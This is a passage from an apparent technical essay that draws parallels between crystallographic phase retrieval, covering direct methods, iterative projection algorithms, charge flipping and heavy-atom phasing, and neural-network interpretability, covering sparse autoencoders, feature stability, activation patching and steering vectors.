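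They suspect that inaccurate triplets are a bigger obstacle than merged atoms. In simulations, their program could solve the small protein crambin at 2 Å if they supplied sufficiently accurate triplet phases. Recent machine-learning results also suggest that Cochran's formula leaves information unused. Li and colleagues trained a neural network, PhiGen, to learn the statistics of triplets from artificial organic structures. With simulated data at 2 Å, it recovered good maps for 85.7% of new structures, compared with 25.8% for a standard direct-methods program. At 1 Å, both succeeded for more than 97%.

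### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder applies a similar constraint to hidden states. Many researchers suspect that a network represents far more concepts than there are numbers in its hidden state, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions for any one input. If this superposition hypothesis is right, individual neurons will often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the investigator needs to find the directions instead.

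The autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, trained on hidden states h recorded from the larger network. It first computes a strength z for each of M features and then uses the strengths to rebuild the hidden state:

z = ReLU(Ah + b),

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + c.

The table A and the offsets b and c are learned, as are the directions d, which all have length 1. Training minimises the average of

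|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and the second penalises using many features or large strengths. The number λ sets the balance between them. Another common design, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to decades of earlier research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, where a "dictionary" is the set of directions.

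Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the network uses three features, with directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The state (−1, 1.73) is then the second feature at strength 2. Because the three directions add up to zero, strengths of (1, 3, 1) give the same state as (0, 2, 0). The penalty is 5λ for (1, 3, 1) and 2λ for (0, 2, 0), so training favours the single feature. Sparsity therefore selects among descriptions that fit the state equally well, as atomicity selects among sets of phases that fit the measured intensities equally well.

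### When the hidden states determine the features

In this example, if only one feature is active at a time, every hidden state lies on one of three rays, and an investigator who plots enough states can see the feature directions. If two features can be active together, the states may fill the whole plane. Any three directions that surround the origin can then reproduce every state using at most two features, so exact reconstruction is no longer enough to identify the true directions.

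The general condition uses the spark, which is the size of the smallest set of directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard result that if the spark is greater than 2m, a state made from at most m features can be made from that few in only one way. In the plane the spark is 3, which is enough for one active feature but not for two. Checking the condition for a large dictionary is computationally infeasible in general, so researchers use approximate substitutes.

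This result assumes that the directions are known. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) considers the harder problem of finding the directions and the strengths together. Given the spark condition and enough random samples, the answer is typically unique up to reordering the features and rescaling each direction, with its strengths rescaled to match. These changes leave the data the same, just as sliding a whole crystal leaves its diffraction intensities the same.

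Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello adapt the theory to imperfect reconstruction in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They require low reconstruction error, feature directions that are nearly at right angles within each combination that occurs, and enough variety in which features occur together. If two features always appeared together, for instance, nothing in the data would separate them. Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders can learn the same dictionary of directions and still assign different features to the same hidden state.

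*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a stronger kind of uniqueness. Suppose a dictionary of M features can describe every hidden state exactly, using at most K at a time, and the data cover all the combinations thoroughly. Then no other suitable dictionary can use fewer features at a time, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. The paper's example is someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for both. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have been better.

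### Different runs, different features

These theorems describe what the data would determine if the assumptions held and training found the best solution. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested what happens in practice by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 between the two encoder directions and also between the two decoder directions. The runs shared only 30% of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% of about 33,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

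Some of the unshared features were still interpretable. One run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test found that this description predicted its activity well. The closest available match in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer words. Across nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Autoencoders trained with the penalty on strengths had matching features more often than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the network truly uses.

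In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features differed from run to run but spanned much the same subspace of the hidden state, so they appear to be different axes for the same subspace. This resembles the rotation ambiguity in a layer of squared neurons, but it affects only some of the directions.

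More training data also increases agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's with 5 million tokens, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether the features would change with more data.

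Peng and colleagues report the most favourable results. Their theory predicts that a small autoencoder will find the most common features and that larger ones will keep them while adding rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features found at a size of roughly 4,000 had matches at all five larger sizes. Between pairs of autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that does not require sparsity, the match rate was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

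These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, because common features can be stable even when much of a very large dictionary is not. They are evidence that some features come from the model rather than from a particular training run. But a feature could also recur because the training method favours it, so recurrence does not establish that the network uses it.

### Tests with known features

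Researchers can check whether an autoencoder finds the true features by testing it on artificial data built from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated hidden states of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, and one found only 3 of the 3,200, although they accounted for about 67% of the variance in the hidden states.

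When some features were much rarer than others, as they seem to be in real networks, each of the four designs accounted for 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. This partly agrees with Peng and colleagues' prediction that common features come first, but here the autoencoders were large enough to hold every feature.

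In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features, some of which were correlated or could be active only when a broader feature was. They gave the autoencoders only 4,096 features, because real autoencoders are not expected to have room for everything in a language model. The best design scored about 0.88 out of 1 at detecting when a true feature was active. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97, so the information was present in the hidden states. The design that reconstructed the states most accurately was poor at finding the true features.

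*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly concludes, from theory and smaller simulations, that autoencoders fully recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. The artificial hidden states in these tests were sparse sums of fixed directions, so the failures cannot be due to a wrong hypothesis about the network. However, artificial data may lack some of the difficulties of real networks and introduce others.

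For crystals, a good fit is much stronger evidence, because one set of atomic positions has to explain every reflection, whereas an autoencoder can use a new combination of features for every hidden state. Sheldrick and colleagues report that, at atomic resolution, a correlation above 65% between measured and calculated intensities almost always means that the structure is correct. The two percentages measure different things, however.

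### Known atoms and hypothetical features

Crystallographers know that a crystal is made of atoms before they try to solve its structure. They usually also know which elements it contains and roughly how many atoms of each, and they know from physics how strongly each element scatters at every angle, so only the atoms' positions are unknown. A direct-methods program can therefore pick the expected number of peaks and reject any that are less than about 1 Å apart.

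An investigator using a sparse autoencoder has to learn the feature directions from the same hidden states that the directions are supposed to explain. The investigator also does not know how many features there are or how many are active at once, and Peng and colleagues' guarantee requires an appropriate choice of the second number. A crystallographer would face a similar problem if the shapes of atoms were unknown and had to be worked out along with their positions.

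The hypothesis itself may also be wrong or incomplete, whereas there is no similar doubt that crystals are made of atoms. Some concepts may correspond to curved surfaces in the space of hidden states rather than single directions, and different runs could then divide the same surface into different flat pieces. Some researchers think that individual neurons are better units.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that features need not be established in advance if they predict the effects of interventions. An investigator can remove or strengthen a feature in a hidden state and see whether the output changes as the feature's description suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features, which recur across runs, from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The stable features therefore also matter most to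 the model's output, which supports the defenders.

But interventions can succeed with quite different sets of features. One of Ghosh and colleagues' tests removed the features associated with one class of text and measured whether recognition of the other classes was unaffected. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the reference autoencoder trained on 500 million, even though almost none of their features closely matched its features. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests of editing facts, autoencoders with partly random components did as well as fully trained ones. A successful intervention shows that changing a direction has the predicted effect, but changing other directions may work equally well. If two runs describe the same subspace with different axes, removing the whole subspace has the same effect in both, so we cannot tell from that experiment which axes, if either,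 the network uses.

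## Iterative algorithms that alternate between constraints

Alternating between phases and atoms let direct methods solve larger structures, and many phasing algorithms do little more than alternate in this way. They start with a guessed map, change it to match the measured amplitudes, change it again to match what the experimenter knows about the density, and repeat until the map satisfies both constraints.

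### Error reduction

Each change is a projection, the smallest change that makes a map satisfy a given constraint. Marchesini's *A unified evaluation of iterative projection algorithms for phase retrieval* describes the two most common ones. In the first, a program computes the map's structure factors, replaces their amplitudes with the measured ones, keeps their phases and recalculates the map. The second, used when the experimenter knows which region holds the atoms, sets the density everywhere else to zero.

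In 1972 R. W. Gerchberg and W. O. Saxton published an algorithm for experiments that measure the intensities of both an image and its diffraction pattern. It imposes the two sets of amplitudes in turn. James Fienup adapted it to experiments that have only the diffraction pattern, using a known region in place of the measured image. Fienup's version, error reduction, repeats the step

new map = P_region(P_amplitudes(map)),

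where each P is a projection.

Suppose an experimenter with the four-site cell knows that only the first two sites hold atoms. Starting with every phase at zero, error reduction gives:

| Step | Phase for h = 1 | Map with the measured amplitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (3.08, 0.50, −0.08, 0.50) |
| 1 | 9.2° | (3.06, 0.75, −0.06, 0.25) |
| 2 | 13.8° | (3.04, 0.88, −0.04, 0.12) |
| 3 | 16.1° | (3.02, 0.94, −0.02, 0.06) |

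At each step, the program sets the last two sites to zero and computes new phases from the other sites. The true phase is 18.4°, and the error halves every time.

### Why alternation gets stuck

Larger problems are rarely this easy, mainly because of the shape of the amplitude constraint. A structure factor with a known amplitude can lie anywhere on a circle, but the midpoint between two points on a circle is not on the circle. Marchesini explains that sets like this produce local minima, where a map does not satisfy both constraints but no similar map comes closer.

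An example in the plane shows how alternating between projections can get stuck. One constraint requires a point to lie on the horizontal axis, and the other requires it to be either (0, 1) or (2, 0). Only (2, 0) satisfies both. If we start at (0, 1), the nearest point on the axis is (0, 0). The nearest of the two allowed points is then (0, 1) again, so the algorithm keeps alternating between (0, 1) and (0, 0) and never reaches (2, 0).

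*Benchmark problems for phase retrieval* (Elser, Lan and Bendory, 2017) reports that on hard crystallographic problems, plain alternation settles into one of many such false solutions within a few steps. Direct-methods programs can still alternate successfully because they also use the triplet relationships, which remove many of the false solutions.

### How reflections escape

Reflect-reflect-relax (RRR) avoids the trap by overshooting. For any two constraints A and B, it moves the current point z to

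z + β[P_B(2P_A(z) − z) − P_A(z)].

The expression 2P_A(z) − z gives the reflection of z through the nearest point that satisfies A, which lies the same distance beyond that point. The number β, between 0 and 2, sets the step size.

In the plane problem, A is the axis, B is the pair of allowed points, and β = 1. Starting from z = (0, 1), the projection onto the axis is (0, 0) and the reflection is (0, −1). The nearest allowed point to the reflection is (0, 1). The two projections differ by (0, 1), so z moves to (0, 2). The reflection is now (0, −2), which is closer to (2, 0) than to (0, 1), so z moves to (2, 2). From there both projections give (2, 0), so z stops moving.

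While the two projections give different points, the difference between them keeps moving z away from the false solution. The iteration can stop only where both projections give the same point, and that point must satisfy both constraints. The final value of z, here (2, 2), is usually not the solution itself.

By 1982, Fienup had found a version of this, called hybrid input-output (HIO), for the case where the region containing the density is known. Inside the region, HIO keeps the amplitude-corrected map. Outside it, HIO subtracts β times the corrected density from the previous value, instead of setting the density to zero. When β = 1, HIO is RRR with the amplitudes as constraint A and the region as constraint B.

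HIO is slower than error reduction on the four-site cell. The phase goes through 0°, 9.2°, 18.4°, 23.0°, 23.0°, 20.7° and 18.5°, then settles on the true value after smaller overshoots. The overshooting only adds steps when a problem has no false solutions.

RRR's predecessor was Elser's difference map, which applies the two projections in both orders and changes the electron density by a multiple of the difference between the results. In tests on artificial crystals, *Phase retrieval by iterated projections* (2003) found that clustering the atoms seemed to reduce the number of iterations by orders of magnitude. *Solution of the crystallographic phase problem by iterated projections* applied the algorithm to measured data. Its largest structure, a designed bundle of protein helices with 479 non-hydrogen atoms, took nearly half a million iterations, or about 30 hours.

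### Charge flipping

Crystallographers usually don't know in advance which parts of the cell are empty. Oszlányi and Sütő, in *Ab initio structure solution by charge flipping*, showed that a very simple rule can find them. Starting from random phases, each cycle has four steps:

1. Compute the density map.
2. Keep every value above a small positive threshold, and reverse the sign of every value below it.
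3. Compute the structure factors of the altered map and keep their phases.
4. Restore the measured amplitudes.

Reversing the sign is a reflection, since it moves a low density to zero and then the same distance beyond. In the four-site cell, error reduction's map after one step was (3.06, 0.75, −0.06, 0.25). With a threshold of 0.5, flipping gives (3.06, 0.75, 0.06, −0.25), and the phase for h = 1 is then exactly 18.4°. Setting the last two values to zero removes half of the error, so moving them twice as far removes all of it. (This treats the total density as known, although the actual method lets it vary.)

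The threshold has to be positive. If only negative densities changed sign, adding enough constant density to the whole map would leave nothing to flip, and any set of phases would count as a solution.

Oszlányi and Sütő tried the method on more than 200 known structures and reported ten in detail, using noise-free simulated data at 0.8 Å resolution. They ran each of the ten from 100 random starts. The method solved eight of them every time, and the other two in 99 and 95 of the runs. The number of cycles varied widely even for one structure, ranging from 115 to 4,220 for a crystal with 156 non-hydrogen atoms in the cell.

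Progress within a run was also uneven. In a typical example, agreement with the data barely changed until about the 210th cycle, then improved sharply over the next ten. Even after finding the structure, the method doesn't settle, because the phases of the flipped map keep alternating between two values.

### The cost of the search

Elser and colleagues measured how quickly the search becomes harder. They simulated two-dimensional crystals on a 128 × 128-pixel grid, with half of the atoms twice as heavy as the others. They gave RRR the noisy amplitudes and the number of pixels the atoms should fill, but not which pixels. A run ended when those pixels held more than 95% of the map's total squared density.

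They expected the difficulty to depend on crowding in the autocorrelation, which has about N² peaks for N atoms. Their measure was therefore N²/V, where V is the effective number of Fourier samples in the data. They also made easy, medium and hard versions by moving atoms to make the intensities more or less uneven, since a few unusually strong reflections seem to help. The average numbers of iterations over 20 runs included:

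| Atoms | N²/V | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 74 | 140 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 2,600 | 37,000 | 300,000 |
| 300 | 21.9 | 350,000 | 9.3 million | 1.4 billion |

The number of iterations grew roughly exponentially with N²/V. Each increase of 1 in N²/V multiplied it by about 1.56 in the easy version, 1.72 in the medium and 1.93 in the hard. At about a millisecond per iteration, the hard crystal with 300 atoms took 16 days on average. The hardest comparable structure solved from real data that Elser and colleagues knew of had an N²/V of about 13.

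Every run eventually found a solution, and exponential growth is still much better than trying every combination of phases. No known algorithm solves the 300-atom crystals quickly, even though the intensities should be enough to determine their structures. Atoms fill about 15% of the pixels in these crystals, well below the one half at which the intensities should stop determining the structure.

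Zhang and Zhang take these results to suggest that the number of atoms should grow no faster than √V for the search to stay practical. This is close to the √N scale of their explicit stability bound, where N is the number of sites. In both cases, the obstacle is crowding in the autocorrelation. They also mention other researchers' numerical experiments linking poor stability to algorithms getting stuck.

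As in charge flipping, the solution appears suddenly. In one of the RRR runs, the chosen pixels' share of the squared density stayed at about 55% for almost the whole search, then jumped past 95% with no earlier sign that the run was getting close.

### Training a network with projections

RRR needs only two constraints with projections that are easy to compute, so it also works on problems unrelated to diffraction. Elser applied it to neural networks in 2019. In a trained network, every neuron must compute the weighted sum of its inputs correctly for every training example. Elser gave each neuron separate copies of its inputs and weights for each example, so that each of these conditions could be satisfied independently. Together, these conditions formed one constraint, and the other required the copies to agree.

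Researchers normally train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum where the loss is still above zero, although adding randomness or extra neurons makes this less likely. RRR can stop only when every condition holds. Elser noted that it could in principle cycle forever, but saw very little evidence of this. Other groups had already treated activations as unknowns to solve for, but they split the network by layers rather than neurons and still used a loss.

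In Elser and Lal's 2026 version, each neuron outputs +1 if its weighted sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The sum's absolute value must also exceed a set margin, which rules out sums near zero. Constraint A requires each neuron's inputs, weights and output to be consistent and to meet the margin, separately for every example. Constraint B requires each output to equal the copies that later neurons receive, and all copies of a weight to be equal across the examples. B also fixes the norm of each neuron's weight vector. The training inputs are part of constraint A, and the correct outputs are part of B.

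The margin makes the networks sparse because each neuron's weight vector has a fixed length, so the neuron can meet a large margin only by concentrating its weights on a few inputs. Elser and Lal usually chose a margin that allows at most three relevant inputs, provided the neuron receives every combination of their values during training. A neuron with three equal weights outputs the majority value of its inputs. If one input is always −1, the output is +1 only when the other two are both +1, so the neuron computes AND.

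### Learning circuits from examples

For their main test, Elser and Lal generated random circuits that turn one string of 32 bits into another through five layers. On average, half of the nodes copied a value from the layer below. In one circuit the rest computed AND or OR, and in the other they took a majority vote of three values. Some connections flipped a bit. The training program received the number and width of the layers, the margin, and some input and output strings, but not the wiring.

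Networks trained on 128 examples did poorly on new strings, but 256 examples seemed to provide enough information, and accuracy was still rising towards 100% when training stopped at a million iterations. This change is consistent with Elser and Lal's estimate of how much information the circuits contain. Specifying a circuit's function takes about 1,868 bits. The 32 output bits of an example are partly redundant, so they supply only about 10.6 bits for the AND/OR circuit and 14.2 for the majority circuit. At those rates, specifying the function takes about 176 examples for the AND/OR circuit and 132 for the majority circuit, both between 128 and 256.

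Gradient descent did much worse. A standard network trained on 256 examples from the majority circuit got every training bit right but only about 74% of the bits for new strings, where guessing would get about half. Smaller training batches made no real difference. The best of four variants with features closer to those of a logic circuit reached 85% with 512 examples.

The comparison favours the projection method, because its margin encodes the fact that the circuits' gates have few inputs. Elser and Lal tried to give gradient descent the same advantage by adding a penalty that pushed each neuron towards having only a few large weights. The penalty did not help with the random circuits, but it did work on a simpler task in which each output bit depends on three neighbouring input bits. On that task, the network got every new string right after training on 160 examples. Forcing each neuron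 to use only three inputs throughout training worked less well than the penalty, because the network could no longer fit even the training data.

### Fitting the data and recovering the circuit

A network that handles new strings correctly has recovered the circuit's function, but not necessarily its wiring. In the first layer, the trained weights clustered near the values expected for copying and for three-input gates. Across all five layers, the trained weights varied much more, unlike the weights of the generating circuit.

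Elser and Lal attribute this to nodes that always carry the same value, such as two copies of one node in the layer below. A later gate gives the same output whether it reads one of them, the other, or part of its input from each, so the examples cannot show which the original circuit did.

Even without such duplicates, reordering the hidden nodes or flipping their signs does not change what the circuit computes, as in tanh networks. For five layers of 32 nodes, these changes alone give about 10¹⁸⁰ equivalent versions. Three training runs from different random starts improved at almost the same rate but reached completely different solutions.

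Some solutions differ in more than order and signs. Elser and Lal trained a network on the full multiplication table for two-bit numbers and found a circuit with nine gates. An exhaustive search then found one with eight. Both give the right answer for all 16 possible inputs, so no further example could distinguish them. In another network, trained to apply the same rule at every position in a string, two output bits computed the rule with different arrangements of gates.

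When crystallographers find a solution, they can usually assume they have recovered the crystal, because their constraints describe the density itself and the remaining alternatives are mostly shifts and mirror images. Elser and Lal's constraints describe a network that could have produced the data, so an investigator would also need evidence from inside the original network to identify it.

The training runs also progress steadily, whereas phase retrieval searches for a long time and then finds the solution suddenly. Elser and Lal say they cannot explain the difference. The enormous number of equivalent networks may be part of the reason, since the algorithm needs to find only one.

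### A learned solver that averages

Because these searches are slow, several researchers have tried to train a network to recover the object directly from the amplitudes. *CNet* (Crasmaru, 2026) reports a failed attempt to do this for isolated objects made of smooth blobs, using the amplitudes of their Fourier transforms. The region containing each object was known, and its lopsided shape ruled out shifted and mirror-image solutions.

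Crasmaru first ran HIO from several random starts. At least one result was correct in 66% to 83% of cases, but an experimenter, who doesn't know the true object, could only pick the result that best fitted the amplitudes, and that one was correct in only 27% to 38%. Some of the wrong results were also compact and non-negative and fitted almost as well. A network trained to choose among the results did no better than choosing by fit (24% compared with 27.5%).

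Crasmaru then built a solver that alternated between imposing the amplitudes and applying a learned correction, and trained it to reproduce the true objects. Its outputs were blurry. Their correlation with the true objects averaged about 0.52 and almost never reached 0.9.

Crasmaru attributes the blur to averaging. If several objects fit the same amplitudes and a solver must give a single answer, the answer with the smallest expected squared error is their average. If the two eight-site crystals with identical intensities are equally likely, the solver minimizes this error by outputting a density of 1 on sites 0 and 1, and 0.5 on sites 2, 3, 4 and 5. This average is neither crystal, and it doesn't fit the data, because its intensity for h = 2 is 2 instead of 4.

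This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Marchesini notes that in two or more dimensions, different objects rarely have exactly the same diffraction pattern. If that is true of Crasmaru's objects, the solver was probably averaging over structures that nearly fit the data and that a more precise solver could have told apart. The result also covers only one solver design, and generative networks can avoid averaging by proposing one structure at a time.

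A model trained in the same way to guess another network's weights from its outputs would have a similar problem. For instance, 2 tanh(3x + 1) and −2 tanh(−3x − 1) are the same function, but averaging their weights gives a network whose weights are all zero and which outputs zero for every input.

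## Adding a known change: heavy atoms and interventions

The algorithms in the previous section have only one set of intensities, so they have to search for the phases. A crystallographer can avoid most of the search by measuring a second crystal that differs from the first only by a few added atoms. Researchers also make deliberate changes to neural networks and record what happens, but a network can react to a change in ways that a crystal ideally does not.

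### One reflection and two derivatives

In isomorphous replacement, the experimenter measures an ordinary crystal, called the native, and a derivative, which is the same crystal with a few heavy atoms such as mercury attached to its molecules. For a protein, soaking the crystal in a solution of heavy atoms can be enough. Each atom adds its own arrow to a structure factor, so the derivative's structure factor is the native one plus the heavy atoms' contribution. Schiltz and Bricogne (2010), in *‘Broken symmetries’ in macromolecular crystallography*, describe this as interference between an unknown wave and a known reference wave. The derivative's intensity is

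|F_derivative|² = |F_native|² + |F_heavy|² + 2|F_native||F_heavy| cos(φ_native − φ_heavy).

The last term depends on the native phase, so the phase now affects something the detector can record.

Suppose a reflection has an amplitude of 10 in the native crystal and 12 in the derivative, and the heavy atoms contribute 4 at a phase of 0°. Then 144 = 100 + 16 + 80 cos φ, which gives cos φ = 0.35. Both +69.5° and −69.5° have this cosine, so the measurements from this derivative are consistent with either as the native phase.

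A second derivative, with heavy atoms in other places, can show which of the two phases is correct. Suppose its heavy atoms contribute an arrow of length 5 at 90°. If the native phase is +69.5°, the native and heavy-atom arrows point in similar directions, and the new amplitude should be 14.8. If it is −69.5°, they largely cancel, and the amplitude should be 5.6. The measured amplitude is 14.8, so the phase is +69.5°. On its own, the second derivative would have left a choice between about 70° and 110°.

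Isaacs (2016), in *A history of experimental phasing in macromolecular crystallography*, traces the method to J. M. Cork's work on alums in 1927. In the earliest examples, the metal atom sat at a centre of symmetry, so only the signs were unknown. In 1951, Johannes Bijvoet's group applied the method to two strychnine salts, one containing sulphur and the other selenium, where the phases could take any value. Because they had only one replacement, they kept both candidate phases for every reflection. The resulting map showed the molecule and its mirror image superimposed, and they used known distances between atoms to begin separating the two. In the example above, averaging the arrows at +69.5° and −69.5° gives an arrow of length 3.5 at 0°, which is a compromise between two answers, like the learned solver's blurred outputs.

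Max Perutz and colleagues first used the method on a protein, horse haemoglobin, in 1954. (Orthogonal Replacement in electron microscopy works similarly, with an antibody fragment in place of the heavy atom.)

### Finding the heavy atoms

The calculation assumes the experimenter knows the heavy atoms' contribution, but nobody knows in advance where the atoms will attach. The difference between the native and derivative amplitudes gives a rough estimate of the contribution's size. In the example, the differences are 2 and 4.8, while the true contributions are 4 and 5. The estimate is poor when the two arrows point in different directions, but over many reflections it is good enough for a Patterson map of the squared differences to show the vectors between heavy atoms.

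Four heavy atoms produce only 12 peaks away from the origin, so this map is much easier to interpret than a protein's map. The experimenter therefore solves the smaller phase problem for the heavy atoms first, calculates their amplitudes and phases from their positions, and uses these to solve the larger problem for the protein.

Adding one mercury atom to a protein of 1,000 atoms changes the intensities by 25% on average, according to a 1956 estimate by Francis Crick and Beatrice Magdoff that Taylor quotes. The protein has far more electrons than the mercury atom, which has 80, but the arrows for the protein's atoms point in all directions and mostly cancel. A thousand arrows of length 7 typically add up to a length of only about 220.

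### When the crystals do not match

The method requires isomorphism, meaning that adding the heavy atoms must leave the rest of the crystal unchanged. Crick and Magdoff calculated that, in a cubic cell 100 Å across, a 0.5% change in the cell's dimensions or a 0.5° rotation of the molecule would change the intensities by 15% on average, more than half the effect of the mercury atom.

In the example, a 15% error in the first derivative's intensity would move the calculated phase from 69.5° to 52° or 85°, depending on the direction of the error. A larger error can make the equation impossible to satisfy, since arrows of length 10 and 4 cannot add up to an arrow longer than 14 or shorter than 6. In 1959 David Blow and Crick turned such mismatches into a probability for each possible phase, which lets experimenters combine several imperfect derivatives.

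*Polyoxometalates* gives a rule of thumb that the cell may change by up to a quarter of the resolution limit, or about 0.6 Å for data at 2.5 Å. Taylor describes crystals of a Newcastle disease virus protein that varied far more, with one cell edge measuring anywhere from 71.8 to 87.0 Å. Eight heavy-atom derivatives gave only an uninterpretable map at 6 Å resolution.

The researchers then used this variation to solve the problem. Crystals with different cell sizes sample the molecule's diffraction pattern at different points, including some that fall between another crystal's reflections. The researchers combined four data sets from different cells, required the molecule to look the same in all of them, and obtained a clear map at 2.0 Å.

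### Changing how an atom scatters

Anomalous scattering makes a similar comparison possible within a single crystal. When the X-ray energy is close to that needed to remove an inner electron from an atom, the atom scatters an extra wave 90° ahead of its usual one. Without this wave, the reflections (h, k, l) and (−h, −k, −l) have equal intensities, because reversing the indices only changes the sign of every phase. The 90° lead keeps the same sign in both reflections, so their intensities can differ.

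Suppose the heavy atoms in the first derivative also scatter an extra wave of amplitude 1. With a native phase of +69.5°, the three contributions to the reflection are (3.5, 9.4), (4, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to an arrow of length 12.8. In the opposite reflection, the native contribution becomes (3.5, −9.4) and the others stay the same, so the length is 11.2. If the native phase were −69.5°, the two amplitudes would be swapped. Comparing them therefore resolves the ambiguity without a second derivative. Hendrickson explains that the two kinds of evidence complement each other because replacement gives the cosine of the angle between the native and heavy-atom waves, and anomalous scattering gives the sine.

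Changing the X-ray energy also changes how strongly the heavy atoms scatter, so measuring one crystal at several energies can replace measuring several derivatives. Hendrickson describes this as making the differences with physics instead of chemistry. It avoids most problems with isomorphism because the atoms stay in place unless the beam damages them. In 1997, isomorphous replacement accounted for more than 80% of the protein structures that crystallographers solved without a similar known structure. From 2008 onwards, anomalous scattering accounted for about 90% of them.

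However, the change must affect only some of the atoms. Schiltz and Bricogne point out that if every atom scattered anomalously to a similar degree, the effect would give no information about the phases. They also show that damage from the beam can be useful if it is confined to known atoms. In one RNA crystal, the beam knocked out bromine atoms so quickly that the standard multi-energy method failed. They modelled the loss of each bromine atom as a simple exponential decay, which let them get phase information from the damage and solve the structure.

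### Patching and steering a network

Activation patching is also a comparison between two nearly identical cases. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the question of how a language model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
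3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones.
4. See how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change.
5. Repeat for other places in the network.

If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark. (The sign swaps inside image classifiers were a partial version of this, since they replaced only the signs.)

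The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Patching from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model represents the language. Patching does not reveal parts of the network that do the same thing for both prompts, such as recognising that the answer should be a place.

A component can be in use even when patching it has no effect. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1), where A and B are both 1 for one prompt and both 0 for another. Its output is 1 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. Copying A = 1 into the second run changes nothing, because B is still 0. Copying A = 0 into the first run reduces the output to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first patch as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the neuron needed only one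 of its inputs, the first patch would change the output and the second would not.

Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing them. An investigator runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in a trait such as formality and averages the difference between their hidden states (formal minus informal) at one layer. Adding a positive multiple of this average while the model writes should make the text more formal.

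Many vectors can have the same effect. In the toy network from the first section, the hidden state (1, 0) gives logits of 2 and 0. Adding (1, 0) to it changes the logits to 4 and 0, and adding (0, −1) changes them to 1 and −3. The logits differ by 4 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical, although the two added vectors are at right angles.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove that, for small changes, if some direction has no effect on the output, adding it to a steering vector gives another vector that works equally well. They also tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, on a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference to the measured traits. Two methods of finding a steering vector gave quite different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32,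 but the resulting texts scored similarly.

The experiments are less convincing than the proof because they compare two steered models. Two vectors that both did very little would also appear equivalent, which may explain why vectors pointing in partly opposite directions scored the same. The proof covers the response to only one prompt at a time. A direction that has no effect for one prompt may affect the response to another, so more prompts could rule out some vectors, much as a second derivative rules out one of two phases. But Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the ambiguity persisted across varied prompts.

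### Responses to a shift in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, study how a network would respond to a change in its training data. Suppose a small fraction h of the data is replaced by new text, such as legal documents. They consider a range of possible weights close to the trained ones, with weights that give a lower loss being more probable, and choose some quantity g that depends on the weights. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of g changes as h increases from zero:

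χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨g⟩/dh = −Cov(g, ΔL).

The angle brackets mean an average over the possible weights, n is the size of the data set, and β controls how strongly the average favours low-loss weights. ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original data. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

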